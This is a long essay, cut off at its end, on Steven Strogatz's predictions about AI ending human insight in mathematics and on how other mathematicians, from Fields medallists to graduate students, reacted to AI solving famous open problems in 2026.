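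The science journalist John Horgan borrowed Strogatz's phrase for the title of his column *The End of Insight*, where he writes that he wishes he had coined it. He had been watching a conversation in which Strogatz and the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld pointed out that mathematical models work less well in fields such as biology and neuroscience, and that when one does work, scientists often don't know why. So Strogatz's worry about understanding is broader than AI, and he would probably have had it without ChatGPT.

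Strogatz gave no date for the end of insight, so no passing deadline could prove him wrong. For most of the next twenty years his prediction looked too gloomy, because mathematicians kept finding proofs that others could follow. The best evidence for the prediction was Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to roughly 250,000 pages according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026). Tao, quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof.

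The part about authoritarianism has turned out to be less accurate. Alpöge's code is public, and Sutherland and dozens of others have run it, so nobody has to take a scientist's word that the theorem is true. In the past, most people who used a difficult theorem had to trust the few specialists who had read the proof. In that respect, computer checking has made mathematics less authoritarian. But people have to trust the AI companies about other things, such as how much help a model had, because the companies control the models and keep some of the best ones private.

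### AlphaZero, 2018

Strogatz's *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine* (New York Times, 26 December 2018) is about AlphaZero, a program made by the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself millions of times. In a hundred games against Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

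AlphaZero's style impressed Strogatz most. He thought of older chess programs as brutes that won by calculating faster, whereas AlphaZero took risks and played beautifully. It seemed to have discovered principles of chess but could not explain them. He compared this with the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries never match. Mathematicians proved it in the 1970s with a computer that worked through more steps than any person could check. Many of their colleagues were annoyed, he wrote, because they already believed the theorem and wanted to know why it was true.

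He then imagined a descendant of AlphaZero that could solve problems of any kind, and called it AlphaInfinity. Its proofs would be elegant and show people why a theorem was true, so at first it would bring a new era of insight. But machines would keep getting faster while human brains did not, and eventually nobody could keep up. AlphaInfinity would then be like an oracle. Scientists could test its answers against experiments, but they would be spectators, "gaping in wonder and confusion".

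The mood is wistful but calm. Strogatz suggested that people might stop minding, since AlphaInfinity could cure all their diseases, and that they would remember the few thousand years of human insight with pride. At least in his own case, this was wrong about the early stages, because by 2026 he minded a great deal and AI had cured very few diseases.

His other predictions have been more accurate. The model that refuted the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was a general-purpose one, as he had imagined, and people learned from it. About a week later, mathematicians used ideas from its proof to settle the sum-product problem, which concerns how many different sums and products a set of numbers must have. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, who recounted these events that summer, hoped they were the start of a golden age.

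People have learned much less from other AI proofs. Two weeks after OpenAI released its 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes, James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper was not written for humans, although he thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

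AI produced its first enlightening proof of a famous result and its first obscure one less than four months apart. Strogatz had expected the obscure proofs to come later, after a period in which people learned from the machine. He had also expected them to be obscure because their ideas were too deep for human brains. The Navier–Stokes paper is hard to follow partly because of how it is written, and the Riemann proof because it is so long. Both may contain ideas that people could understand once someone has extracted them. If so, insight had not yet ended in 2026, and mathematicians had only fallen behind on their reading.

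### Pi Day, 2025

Strogatz did not treat every advance as a threat. In June 2022, he interviewed Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* about the effort to formalize mathematics in Lean. Mathematicians then mostly used Lean to check proofs that people had written and understood.

By 14 March 2025 he was more worried. In a Pi Day interview on the American radio programme *Science Friday*, he was asked how AI was changing mathematics. He said that some mathematicians saw it as an existential threat to their subject, and that he was one of them, according to the transcript of *Pi, Anyone?* (2025). The threat he meant was "just answers without insight". He thought that "the days when we will understand math may be numbered", and that computers would soon produce correct mathematics while people sat there with their mouths open.

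This was essentially the oracle from 2018, but he now expected it in the near future. As a real example, he cited AI that can predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. That work had won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the year before, but it had not shown biologists what principles the AI relied on. He said the same was true in mathematics, where AI systems were much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions.

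The rest of the conversation was less gloomy. When the host, Ira Flatow, called the prospect scary, Strogatz replied that whether it was scary was an open question, because the answers might greatly help medicine and engineering. He pointed out that doctors treat severe depression with electroconvulsive therapy, although they don't know in detail how it affects the brain. He also said that friends who knew more about AI than he did had told him not to get worked up about a souped-up calculator.

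His view has proved more accurate than his friends'. The Riemann proof came twenty months later and fits his description well. It is correct and impressive, and people don't yet understand it. But it is an extreme case, and he had predicted this for mathematics in general.

On 27 March 2026 *Science Friday* played the remark to two other mathematicians. According to Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins agreed that an oracle would be unsatisfying but expected people to respond by looking for a proof they could understand. She said mathematicians celebrate colleagues for finding new proofs of old theorems almost as much as for proving new ones. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked why an AI that could prove an awesome theorem could not also explain it really well.

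Litt's question is a good objection to what Strogatz said in 2025. An AI that is bad at explaining today may be good at it in a year, and a reader can ask it as many questions as necessary. AI may improve more slowly at explaining than at proving, because a computer can check a proof automatically but can't so easily check whether an explanation is clear. Still, being good at proofs doesn't make a machine bad at explaining them. The danger Strogatz described would last only if some mathematics is too complicated for people to understand, however well a machine explains it.

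### The congress in Philadelphia, July 2026

By the summer of 2026, Strogatz was talking about AI regularly. In a June episode of Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, he and his co-host, the physicist Janna Levin, discussed whether AI might take over mathematics. They recorded another episode about AI on 23 July, and he remarked that anything they said "could be obsolete by next week", according to Quanta's transcript.

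Three days later they hosted a live panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians, the profession's largest conference, held every four years. The panellists were Kontorovich, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society. Strogatz opened by telling the audience that mathematicians have "had a good run" of three or four thousand years on their own (transcript, Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026).

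He then raised a worry he thought mathematicians had but did not say out loud. AI was already helpful, he said, but what would happen when it could do everything mathematicians do, only much better? He thought it obvious that AI would solve problems better than people and ask questions that people found interesting. He expected it even to explain mathematics better than Martin Gardner, the American writer whose columns and books popularized mathematical puzzles. "Will it still be fun for us to do math?" he asked.

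In 2025 Strogatz had feared that AI would not be able to explain its answers, but he now expected it to explain them better than anyone. That would answer Litt's objection but leave even less for people like Strogatz to do, since a person could understand a great deal of mathematics and still have nothing to add to it.

Vakil was unconvinced and said that debates about what happens after a "singularity", a point at which AI progress becomes impossible to predict, tend to have little value. Strogatz replied that he kept hearing mathematicians say they would still have taste, meaning a better sense of what is interesting. He thought this was true "only for the short term". Vakil then offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years, and said that people who expect humans to become unnecessary need some evidence.

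That autumn, the evidence supported one of Strogatz's three predictions much more than the others. Six weeks after the panel, AI solved Navier–Stokes. But Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told AFP in September, in an article published by The Straits Times, that AI was not yet making the creative leaps that produce new mathematics. Maynard's difficulty with OpenAI's paper also suggests that AI could not yet explain things better than Gardner.

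Venkatesh's reply was more personal. In graduate school, he met people who were much better at mathematics than he was and realised he would never catch up. He was happy to spend his life on it anyway because it was a beautiful field, and he thought people would go on doing mathematics for the same reason. His reply is a good answer to whether mathematics will still be fun, but it is less helpful on whether anyone will be paid to do it, because his classmates left him plenty of unsolved problems and AI may not.

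Strogatz seemed to agree with him about the fun. Later in the discussion he objected to people who defend school geometry as exercise for the mind. He said that geometry is a magnificent human creation, and that people play football because it is a beautiful game as well as to exercise their legs. He wanted to do mathematics because it made him happier: "I wanna do math while I'm alive."

A graduate student in the audience worried that AI would solve all the easier problems that beginners need. Strogatz suggested starting a new area, or moving into applied mathematics and asking a friend in psychology for questions, because science might be "more resistant than math". Vakil answered that very few graduate students can invent new fields. Strogatz's advice is also hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks, since an AI that can ask interesting questions could open new areas too.

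He then suggested, more hopefully, that the AI companies might only be playing with mathematics for their own purposes and might soon lose interest, in which case mathematicians might have the subject "back to ourselves again for a while". Kontorovich said he expected exactly this. The companies have not lost interest so far. OpenAI released its ten results less than a week later, and the companies' biggest mathematical projects were still to come.

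The mood in the room was friendly, and the audience laughed often. Strogatz's long-term view was darker than that of many people at the congress. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians there. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. Their optimism is compatible with Strogatz's view, because he too thought AI was useful for now.

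### From jokes to tears

About two months after joking with the panel, Strogatz cried while talking to *Wired*. His view of what AI could eventually do had hardly changed, but OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes in the meantime, so he no longer had to imagine a machine beating mathematicians to one of their most famous problems. The companies had also shown no sign of losing interest.

Strogatz seems to have long expected something like this, and he was still shaken when it came, as people often are when a parent dies after a long illness. His earlier writing makes it unlikely that he was reacting only to a single week's news, though that news explains why he cried in September rather than July.

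But he had not predicted everything he would later grieve for. In 2006, 2018 and 2025 he wrote and talked about insight, and almost never about friendship, careers or two people working at a blackboard. By November, when he spoke to *Die Zeit*, these had become his central concerns. Perhaps he had always cared about them and assumed they were safe. It may also have been easier to see what people gained from working on open problems once the problems started to disappear.

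In September he told AFP that AI could easily solve the questions mathematicians find interesting in research. That claim was too strong, because the next month OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it received. On *Radiolab* in October and with Robert Wright in November, he returned to his question from 2006 of whether human insight was ending.

He sounded most cheerful on the 3Blue1Brown podcast, where he called the field "anything but dead". He gave young people similar advice in *Die Zeit*, in the same interview in which he described his grief, so he was not simply tailoring his message to each audience. The podcast's audience may still have affected his tone, because many of its listeners are young people who love mathematics and are deciding whether to study it, and few teachers would express only grief to them.

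### *Big Math* and the publicity for it

Strogatz also had a book coming out, *Big Math* (2026), written with Alex Townsend, a fellow mathematician at Cornell. The title refers to mathematics that computers carry out on huge problems, some with millions of unknowns. The American edition appeared on 10 November and the British edition on 19 November. The American publisher calls it a "dazzling and unsettling book" about mathematics that is starting to drift beyond human grasp, even as it brings greater benefits. The description of the British edition is darker and raises the question of what happens if this mathematics "no longer needs us at all".

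Publishers write these descriptions to sell books, so they are weak evidence of what the authors think. Kirkus Reviews' *BIG MATH* calls the book a broad history of mathematics, which doesn't sound like a lament. Science Friday's *‘Big Math’ is here, and humans can shape its potential* (2026), the excerpt that appeared on 6 November, is hopeful. It tells of Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who learned in 2014 that she had breast cancer. She asked her doctors how patients like her usually did at their hospital, and nobody could tell her, although the records existed. She began to wonder whether a computer could find warning signs in mammograms long before a radiologist saw anything.

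Strogatz had already expressed hope for AI in medicine in the AlphaZero essay, where he welcomed a program that found strokes and other emergencies on brain scans about as accurately as experts and 150 times faster. Most people would accept an answer without an explanation if it saved a life. A patient needs the right diagnosis, and it matters much less who made it. In pure mathematics, the explanation is often the main thing people want, so there is less benefit to offset the loss. This helps explain why he can be hopeful about machine-powered mathematics in medicine but sad about it in pure mathematics.

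He and Townsend interviewed Barzilay in autumn 2025, so they were working on the book well before AI solved any of the famous problems of 2026. Publishers usually choose a date many months ahead, so nobody could have timed the book to follow the Navier–Stokes news, but he and Townsend were well placed to talk about AI and mathematics when it broke. They published an essay in the *New York Times* on 22 September, seven weeks before the American edition came out. *The Daily*, *Radiolab* and the conversation with Wright all came within about two months of that essay.

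The book launch probably explains some of this activity, since authors with a new book accept more invitations and their publicists look for more. It also gave Strogatz a reason to emphasise the stakes, because a book about mathematics slipping out of human control is easier to sell if people are worried about that. The number of interviews he gave may therefore overstate how upset he was.

The book launch is a poor explanation for his views, though. He made the central claim in 2006, when he had no book on the subject to sell, and repeated it in March 2025, twenty months before this one came out. He adapted the 2018 essay from his forthcoming book *Infinite Powers*, so it did have a commercial side, but that book is about calculus. The launch also doesn't explain why he cried in an interview or why his voice broke on the telephone with Thompson, since that would be a strange way to promote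 a book whose published excerpt is about saving lives.

### Whether he contradicts himself

Strogatz described enormous grief and also called the field anything but dead. These statements are easier to reconcile if one separates doing mathematics from discovering it. A person who works through Archimedes' estimate of pi is doing mathematics, even though Archimedes found it more than two thousand years ago. Strogatz has been confident that people will keep doing this, and his remark about geometry in July explains why. He has been much less confident that they will keep making discoveries, and in 2018 he was already describing future scientists as spectators.

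Levin gave a good example of the difference in Philadelphia. She once had to solve Einstein's equations for a black hole herself, although she could have looked up the solution, and she called it a great moment in her life. AI can't stop a student who wants that experience from having it. But a journal would not have published Levin's solution, because someone else had found it first.

The distinction leaves unclear what he thinks will happen to understanding. He said in 2025 that people would soon lose it, and in July 2026 that AI would be a better teacher than Gardner. Both could be true if, as in the AlphaZero essay, AI first teaches people a great deal and then goes beyond what they can understand.

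Strogatz told the panel that human taste would matter only in the short term, but he did not say whether he meant two years or twenty. A student starting a five-year doctorate needs to know how long this first stage will last, though a professor near the end of a career may not.

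## What other mathematicians say they feel

Strogatz bases his claim that many mathematicians feel enormous grief largely on what colleagues have told him. On *The Daily*, in an episode that Daily Maverick dates to 13 October, he said most of them were going through the stages of grief, with some bargaining, some accepting and some still in denial. But he also mentioned a colleague who did not seem to be grieving and who compared the new models to a new telescope, because people can see further with it but still decide where to point it. Many mathematicians have publicly described their own reactions, and those accounts test his claim better than his impressions do.

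### Hugo Duminil-Copin

Hugo Duminil-Copin's tears drew the most attention after Strogatz's. Duminil-Copin is a professor at the University of Geneva and at IHES, a research institute near Paris. He won a Fields Medal in 2022 for his work on phase transitions, such as a heated magnet losing its magnetism. On the night of OpenAI's October release, he cried so hard that he woke his daughter. He said the company had annihilated his field of research and wanted to prove it could "massacre us". The release covered 16 questions he had been working on for years, according to Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’*, an article on an Indian education site.

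Revue21's *Maths et IA* reports that he said this on France Inter, a French public radio station, the day after the release. Daily Maverick reports that he said it to Derek Thompson. The radio station is the more likely source because Revue21 gives the line about annihilation in French, but he may have repeated it to Thompson.

He also wrote a note for Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. According to Daily Maverick's summary, he wrote that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, in a lecture, paper or grant proposal, had been solved overnight. He had expected a few of them to be solved eventually, but not all at once, and described himself as paralysed. He told colleagues at the French Mathematical Society that all his avenues of research were gone, according to an AFP report carried by Vanguard, *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026).

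Five weeks before the release, Duminil-Copin published an essay, *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), that helps explain his reaction. Much of it is about percolation, a mathematical model of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. In this model, each link between neighbouring points on an endless grid is open at random with probability p. If p is small, the open links form only finite clusters. Above a critical value, p_c, an infinite cluster appears. The probability that a given point belongs to an infinite cluster is written θ(p). The most famous conjecture in the field is that θ(p_c) = 0, meaning that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value.

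Duminil-Copin tried and failed to prove this conjecture early in his career, but he considered his relationship with it a success. He met Vincent Tassion, his main co-author in percolation, because both were trying to solve the same simplified version. Trying to prove a similar statement about the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, led him to work with Michael Aizenman. They and Vladas Sidoravicius proved it, reviving a technique from the 1980s that later helped settle many other problems. His failed attempts also gave him dozens of ideas he used elsewhere.

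Duminil-Copin had gained friends and methods from an open problem he never solved, and Strogatz told *Die Zeit* something very similar about years of shared work. In August, Duminil-Copin already thought AI would probably prove the conjecture before people did. He had hoped that a young mathematician would one day show everyone what they had missed, though he added that losing this pleasure was not the main issue. If every major problem he had mentioned in public really was solved in October, this conjecture was one of them.

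An anonymous X user objected that finding the solution cannot annihilate a field of research. Duminil-Copin's career partly supports this objection, since proving the Ising statement gave him and others more to do. But he and his co-authors had found that proof themselves and knew what else the method might be good for. In October, his field received a batch of solutions that none of its members had found, from a model that could perhaps answer their next questions too. People can still study the field as a body of knowledge, but he may have lost the chance to work in it as he used to.

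Thierry Berthier, a mathematician at the University of Limoges, and Charaf Louhmadi, an engineer, replied more carefully in Atlantico's *Non, l’IA n’est pas l’ennemie des mathématiciens et des chercheurs* (2026). They argue that AI upends research but doesn't make it useless, because the value of scientific work shifts to choosing questions and to checking and understanding the answers, if institutions adapt. Duminil-Copin could agree with this and still be miserable, because choosing questions for a machine is a different job from the one he described in August.

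Another X user pointed out that he was obviously not losing his job. That makes his testimony more useful, because a Fields medallist with two positions has little reason to fear for his salary or reputation and was probably crying about the work itself.

### The reactions on Proofs and Prompts

Four mathematicians, Raphael Appenzeller, Francesco Fournier-Facio, Simon Machado and Anand Rao Tadipatri, started the blog Proofs and Prompts as a public forum, Tasmin Chu explains in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*. On 8 October, two days after the release, its hosts posted *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). They wanted a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling" and invited readers to email short reactions for another week. Contributors gave their names but not their affiliation or career stage, to show that they were all in this together. Daily Maverick reports that the collection contained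 well over a hundred reactions by 18 October. The hosts had planned to stop collecting by then, so it has probably not grown much since.

Only one of the first five entries in the collection mentions sadness, though Daily Maverick's columnist thought the collection read like a book of condolence. In that entry, Nicholas Williams wrote that it felt like the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart, and that this was sad for those who like solving them. Tim Santens, who had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction", was amazed. Roman Sauer was stunned, and Henry Bradford felt disoriented and bewildered.

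At the end of a week-long national holiday in China, Xiaolei Wu woke to many messages containing the same PDF. In its section on group theory, Wu recognised almost all the major open problems in the field. One concerned Thompson's group F, a famous example that Wu had often tried to understand with ChatGPT's help. Wu had expected this day, but perhaps a year later. Some colleagues were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields were not so important, a stage Wu said was "already passed".

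There are more than a hundred testimonies, but the contributors were not necessarily all grieving. They wrote within days of a shock, when many people don't yet know what they feel. Some who were only stunned on 8 October may have been grieving by November, and others may have got over it.

### What they had lost

The contributors who were plainly upset had lost different things. Matt Zaremsky's group had been making about one breakthrough a year on the Boone–Higman conjecture. Those advances are still correct and other people can still use them, but Zaremsky lost the chance to finish what he had started. Alain Valette, with 46 years of work behind him, felt stabbed in the back because the questions that had guided his career were gone. Few people will start again on new questions so late in a career, but he had already had decades of the kind of work that younger mathematicians may never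 get to do.

For some mathematicians, a quick answer is a loss even when it is correct, because it ends the part of the work they enjoy. Daily Maverick reports that Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, had looked forward to thinking quietly for years about a percolation problem she loved, and that she grieved for that time rather than for the answer. She also had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Naomi Sweeting, a 29-year-old mathematician who teaches at MIT, told Revue21 that the essence of mathematics is banging your head against a wall for months, and that she wants to understand how to reach the answer, not simply have it.

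Giovanni Mongardi of the University of Bologna feared that mathematicians would be demoted from that work to priests of a "Machine-God", interpreting its pronouncements for everyone else. Strogatz counts people who explain mathematics among its heroes, but Mongardi's priests would be explaining results they had no part in finding.

For some young mathematicians, the more urgent problem was getting a job. Tristan Humbert was applying for postdoctoral posts and spent the morning after the release frantically redrafting a research plan that had become obsolete. Stegemeyer, the postdoc in Freiburg who complained about long publication records, is at the same stage. Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft, and wanted mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for them to establish themselves. Chu, in her essay, expects early-career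 mathematicians to leave in large numbers within five years, and notes that many are already financially insecure. Universities could relieve some of these career fears by changing how they hire, but that would not give Chu back the problem she lost.

Credit is another grievance, though not everyone whose ideas the model used felt robbed. Henry Wilton objected that OpenAI's valuable models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made available for free, and that the company named no authors on its manuscripts. Sauer had a more direct claim than most. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold, a smooth space of any dimension, with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and concluded that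 mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what a mathematician does, because retreating to whatever still seems uniquely human would leave them with less and less.

Wilton was also angry about how OpenAI released its results. If the company had wanted to destroy the mathematical community, Wilton wrote, "this would be a great way to go about it". OpenAI had not submitted the results to journals or disclosed how it selected the problems and how often it failed. The Association for Human Mathematics also complained that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Duminil-Copin attributed a motive to the company in his remark about a massacre.

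OpenAI could have avoided some of this anger by publishing more slowly or by talking first to the people working on the problems. Zaremsky and Chu would still have felt their losses, because they would have learned the answer from even a courteous announcement. Strogatz's claim is about what AI does to mathematics, so anger at one company's conduct supports it only weakly. Many of the October testimonies mix that anger with grief over what AI itself does.

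### Before October

Some mathematicians had expressed the same feelings before the October release, so it can't be the only cause. Kirwin Hampshire, who in August described the sun setting on a heroic age, also wrote an essay that Alberto quotes in *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In it, Hampshire imagines someone building Jorge Luis Borges's library of Babel, which contains every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. In Hampshire's version, a mechanism picks out the masterpieces, and they appear as fast as publishers can scoop them up. Hampshire was disturbed by the possibility that the machine's work would be excellent and that there would be far too much of it for anyone's own contribution to matter, whereas people often complain that AI buries good work under bad.

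Chu's distress also goes back to August. In *Mathematicians need to act*, she describes waking up to a text from a friend saying that OpenAI's model had proved the existence of a nonsofic group, one that cannot be approximated in a certain way by finite groups. She had known the problem since she was an undergraduate, and she was first shocked, then angry. Coda Story reports that she wrote that she had spent the day "crashing out", slang for losing one's composure, and had learned that top mathematicians she knew were doing the same. She called the essay a polemic and used it to urge mathematicians not to collaborate with AI companies. Her grief in October was consistent with what she had felt for months, but she was also campaigning, which gave her a reason to describe the damage vividly.

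An unnamed doctoral student's post about a "spiritual crisis" went viral, according to Mint's *Zero-sum game?*. The student thought AI was taking away the most meaningful part of the work and turning mathematicians into spectators, a word Strogatz had also used in his AlphaZero essay. Richard Schwartz, a 60-year-old professor at Brown University, wrote a short story in September about one of the last mathematicians there, who spends his days deciphering obscure texts produced by an AI. In June 2035 he learns that the AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis after a final prompt from an influencer, who admits to understanding none of the proof. The real proof arrived about two months after Schwartz published the story, more than eight years before the story's date.

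Jacob Tsimerman has also used the word "grieving". He won a Fields Medal in July and announced within hours that he was leaving to work for OpenAI. The journalist Kevin Hartnett, who had profiled him for Quanta Magazine, wrote afterwards that the article read like a requiem for a field. Tsimerman's example shows that a mathematician can grieve over the change AI is causing without opposing AI. Someone who expects AI to take over research has a reason both to grieve and to join one of the companies developing it.

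### Mathematicians who feel otherwise

Other mathematicians are enjoying themselves. Marcus du Sautoy, an Oxford professor who, like Strogatz, writes popular books about mathematics, says AI has reinvigorated his research. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Matt Baker wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that AI is "a fantastic tool" for someone at his stage of career. He had used it to prove and formalize new theorems and to create software. In the same post, he warned that mathematicians must protect what needs protecting before AI destroys it for good.

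Many of the mathematicians who are pleased with AI say it has taken over some of their chores. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would previously have taken weeks. He felt like a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra as well. At the July congress, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez told Understanding AI that ChatGPT had constructed an example he needed and that he would have struggled to find even with a computer program. The example was one part of a larger project that was still his. Najib Idrissi, in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), describes finally doing something with years of notes he had marked as interesting for later.

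These mathematicians were still choosing the problems and deciding what to do with the answers. Their accounts also date from before 6 October, when some of their colleagues discovered that a model could finish a whole project in one go. Gowers had a smaller experience of this kind before then. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. He described the experience as "very strange and not particularly pleasant". In 2000 he had predicted a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of research, but he did not expect it to last long.

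Kevin Buzzard, whom Strogatz interviewed about Lean in 2022, says he prepared for this years ago. Strogatz had also seen it coming and written about it, but he still cried. One difference is that Buzzard had moved from number theory to teaching mathematics to computers, so he has less to give up when they improve.

Two senior French scientists are the calmest people quoted in AFP's report, published by Vanguard. François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, has legitimate concerns about how people will enter the profession but is "not at all pessimistic" about the science. He thinks mathematicians should become more ambitious if AI removes some obstacles. Stéphane Mallat, who won the French national research centre's gold medal in 2025, acknowledged the emotional shock and compared it with the arrival of tractors. He said farm workers had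 to leave the countryside and retrain, which was a tragedy for some, but people who know mathematics can do an enormous number of other things.

Mallat addresses unemployment, which neither Duminil-Copin nor Chu had described. A mathematician who moves to a bank will be paid well but may still miss the problem they were working on. Charles comes closer to answering them, because a more ambitious mathematician would have new problems to love, though it is unclear whether those problems will stay open long enough. Charles also sits on the unpaid advisory group that OpenAI consulted, so critics of the group could say that he has a stake in cooperation working out.

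András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, admits he fears for mathematicians' jobs, including his own. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he still objects to preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working, which is roughly what Strogatz's national park would do. He wants mathematicians to preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, and to welcome discoveries whoever or whatever makes them.

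Not all the mathematicians who have decided to do without AI are grieving. Peter Scholze, a German Fields medallist, says he will go on thinking without it. *Some Notes on AI* quotes his view that its influence is already "strongly negative, for humanity, for democracy, and for the planet", which is more a judgement about society than a description of how he feels about doing mathematics. Some members of the Association for Human Mathematics display a red "No AI here" banner on their professional web pages. Urschel uses AI but prefers to solve problems alone, which he can still do unless it bothers him that a machine could have solved them first.

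In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, writes that doing mathematics felt different in a few papers that involved substantial AI assistance. Sadhukhan enjoys discovering an idea that is already known, but feels an additional happiness when it seems new. Sadhukhan is excited about the mathematics AI may bring within reach, but fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people can understand them. Sadhukhan used ChatGPT to help draft the essay.

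Several mathematicians, including Sadhukhan, feel both enthusiasm and grief about AI, as Strogatz does. Idrissi finds AI useful but is extremely concerned about its environmental, economic and political effects. In early 2026, Daniel Litt expected AI to help him do the best work of his life, but he has also written an essay called *The end of mathematics*.

### The Fields medallists' letter

The joint letter of September is the most prominent collective statement. Its 25 signatories included Duminil-Copin and Cédric Villani, another French medallist. Fewer than 70 people have ever won a Fields Medal, so the signatories are a large share of the profession's most honoured members.

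Most of the letter is a complaint about how AI companies behave. The signatories wrote that companies often rush to announce solutions, which leaves no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work, Mint reports. They thought this raised severe questions of attribution and plagiarism. They accepted that AI could enhance genuine mathematical study, and wrote that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control the technology. They also described a "general threat to intellectual work" and expected other professions to face similar problems. The tone of the letter suggests that the medallists were trying to prevent a loss rather than mourning one that had already happened.

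The signatories came closer to mourning in one passage, where they wrote that without mathematicians willing to develop an AI's ideas, those ideas "would never become fully alive" and the chain by which mathematicians pass their subject on would be lost. Strogatz's voice broke over the same thought when he talked to Thompson about Archimedes' letter. He spoke about how it made him feel, while the medallists used it to argue for better conduct.

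A joint letter is a poor place to look for private feelings, because 25 people have to agree on every sentence. Duminil-Copin signed this one, and a few weeks later he told a radio audience that he had cried. Villani described "an end-of-history atmosphere" after the Navier–Stokes announcement, according to Revue21. The letter doesn't show whether the other signatories feel as bad as Duminil-Copin or are perfectly cheerful.

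The Leiden Declaration, an earlier open letter, is even less about grief, though it has far more signatories. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A working group released it in June, partly because of concern that AI-generated results were making it unclear what mathematicians had proved. It makes recommendations to mathematicians, institutions and policymakers, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration shows that concern about AI was widespread before the biggest results, but signing a request for clearer standards doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels sad.

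### Who chose to speak

Almost everyone who testified on Proofs and Prompts volunteered. This self-selection probably makes grief look more common than it is, as it did in Strogatz's letters. The hundred or so contributors are also probably less than 1% of the world's research mathematicians. Their accounts are good evidence that some students, some senior professors and at least one Fields medallist feel grief, but they don't show what proportion of mathematicians do.

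The contributors were also spread unevenly across mathematics. Zaremsky, Wu and Wilton all mention the Boone–Higman conjecture, so several accounts concern the same few losses in group theory, one of the areas the release affected most. Mathematicians whose problems were still open on 7 October had less reason to write in. If AI solves those problems too, the feeling may spread, but in October much of the profession had lost little directly.

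Selection can also make grief look less common than it is. Contributors had to sign their names, and a postdoc looking for work might not want a future employer to read about a crisis of purpose. Someone who was delighted might have kept quiet too, since it would be tactless to celebrate alongside colleagues who were describing their losses. It is hard to know which group stayed silent more often.

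Journalists then chose which of these reactions to report. News of Duminil-Copin's tears reached newspapers and websites in several countries within two weeks, and a story about a mathematician who was not upset would not have spread as far. The mathematicians interviewed at the July congress had not put themselves forward in the same way, and many of them were optimistic, but they spoke before Navier–Stokes and the October release.

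AFP obtained a better, though tiny, sample after the AI companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis in late October. This conjecture in computer science says that solving certain problems requires trying nearly every combination, as with a padlock whose code you don't know. OpenAI had asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped formulate the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT to check its result. AFP asked all three how they had felt, so they hadn't come forward because of their feelings, though OpenAI might not have picked anyone openly hostile to it. Their answers appear in Boursorama's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*

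Paturi was surprised. The hypothesis had guided much of the field's research for thirty years, but he did not think the work built on it would be lost. Ryan Williams, who had been one of the best-known sceptics of the hypothesis, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was less cheerful than the other two. He would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the reasoning and whose hand he could shake.

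## Surveys, experiments and the precedent of Go

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of mathematicians how AI makes them feel. The closest thing is a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs. The three early-career mathematicians at MIT who ran it thought that Fields medallists and professors with secure jobs had dominated the discussion. Most respondents said they felt less motivated to do research and had become less likely to stay in the profession.

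### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected survey answers for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* between 17 September and 8 October, so nearly all came after the Navier–Stokes announcement and before OpenAI's mass release. They asked colleagues to send an online form round their departments, and it also spread through conference group chats. The respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

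The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, an essay in a newsletter about AI, gives some of the main figures:

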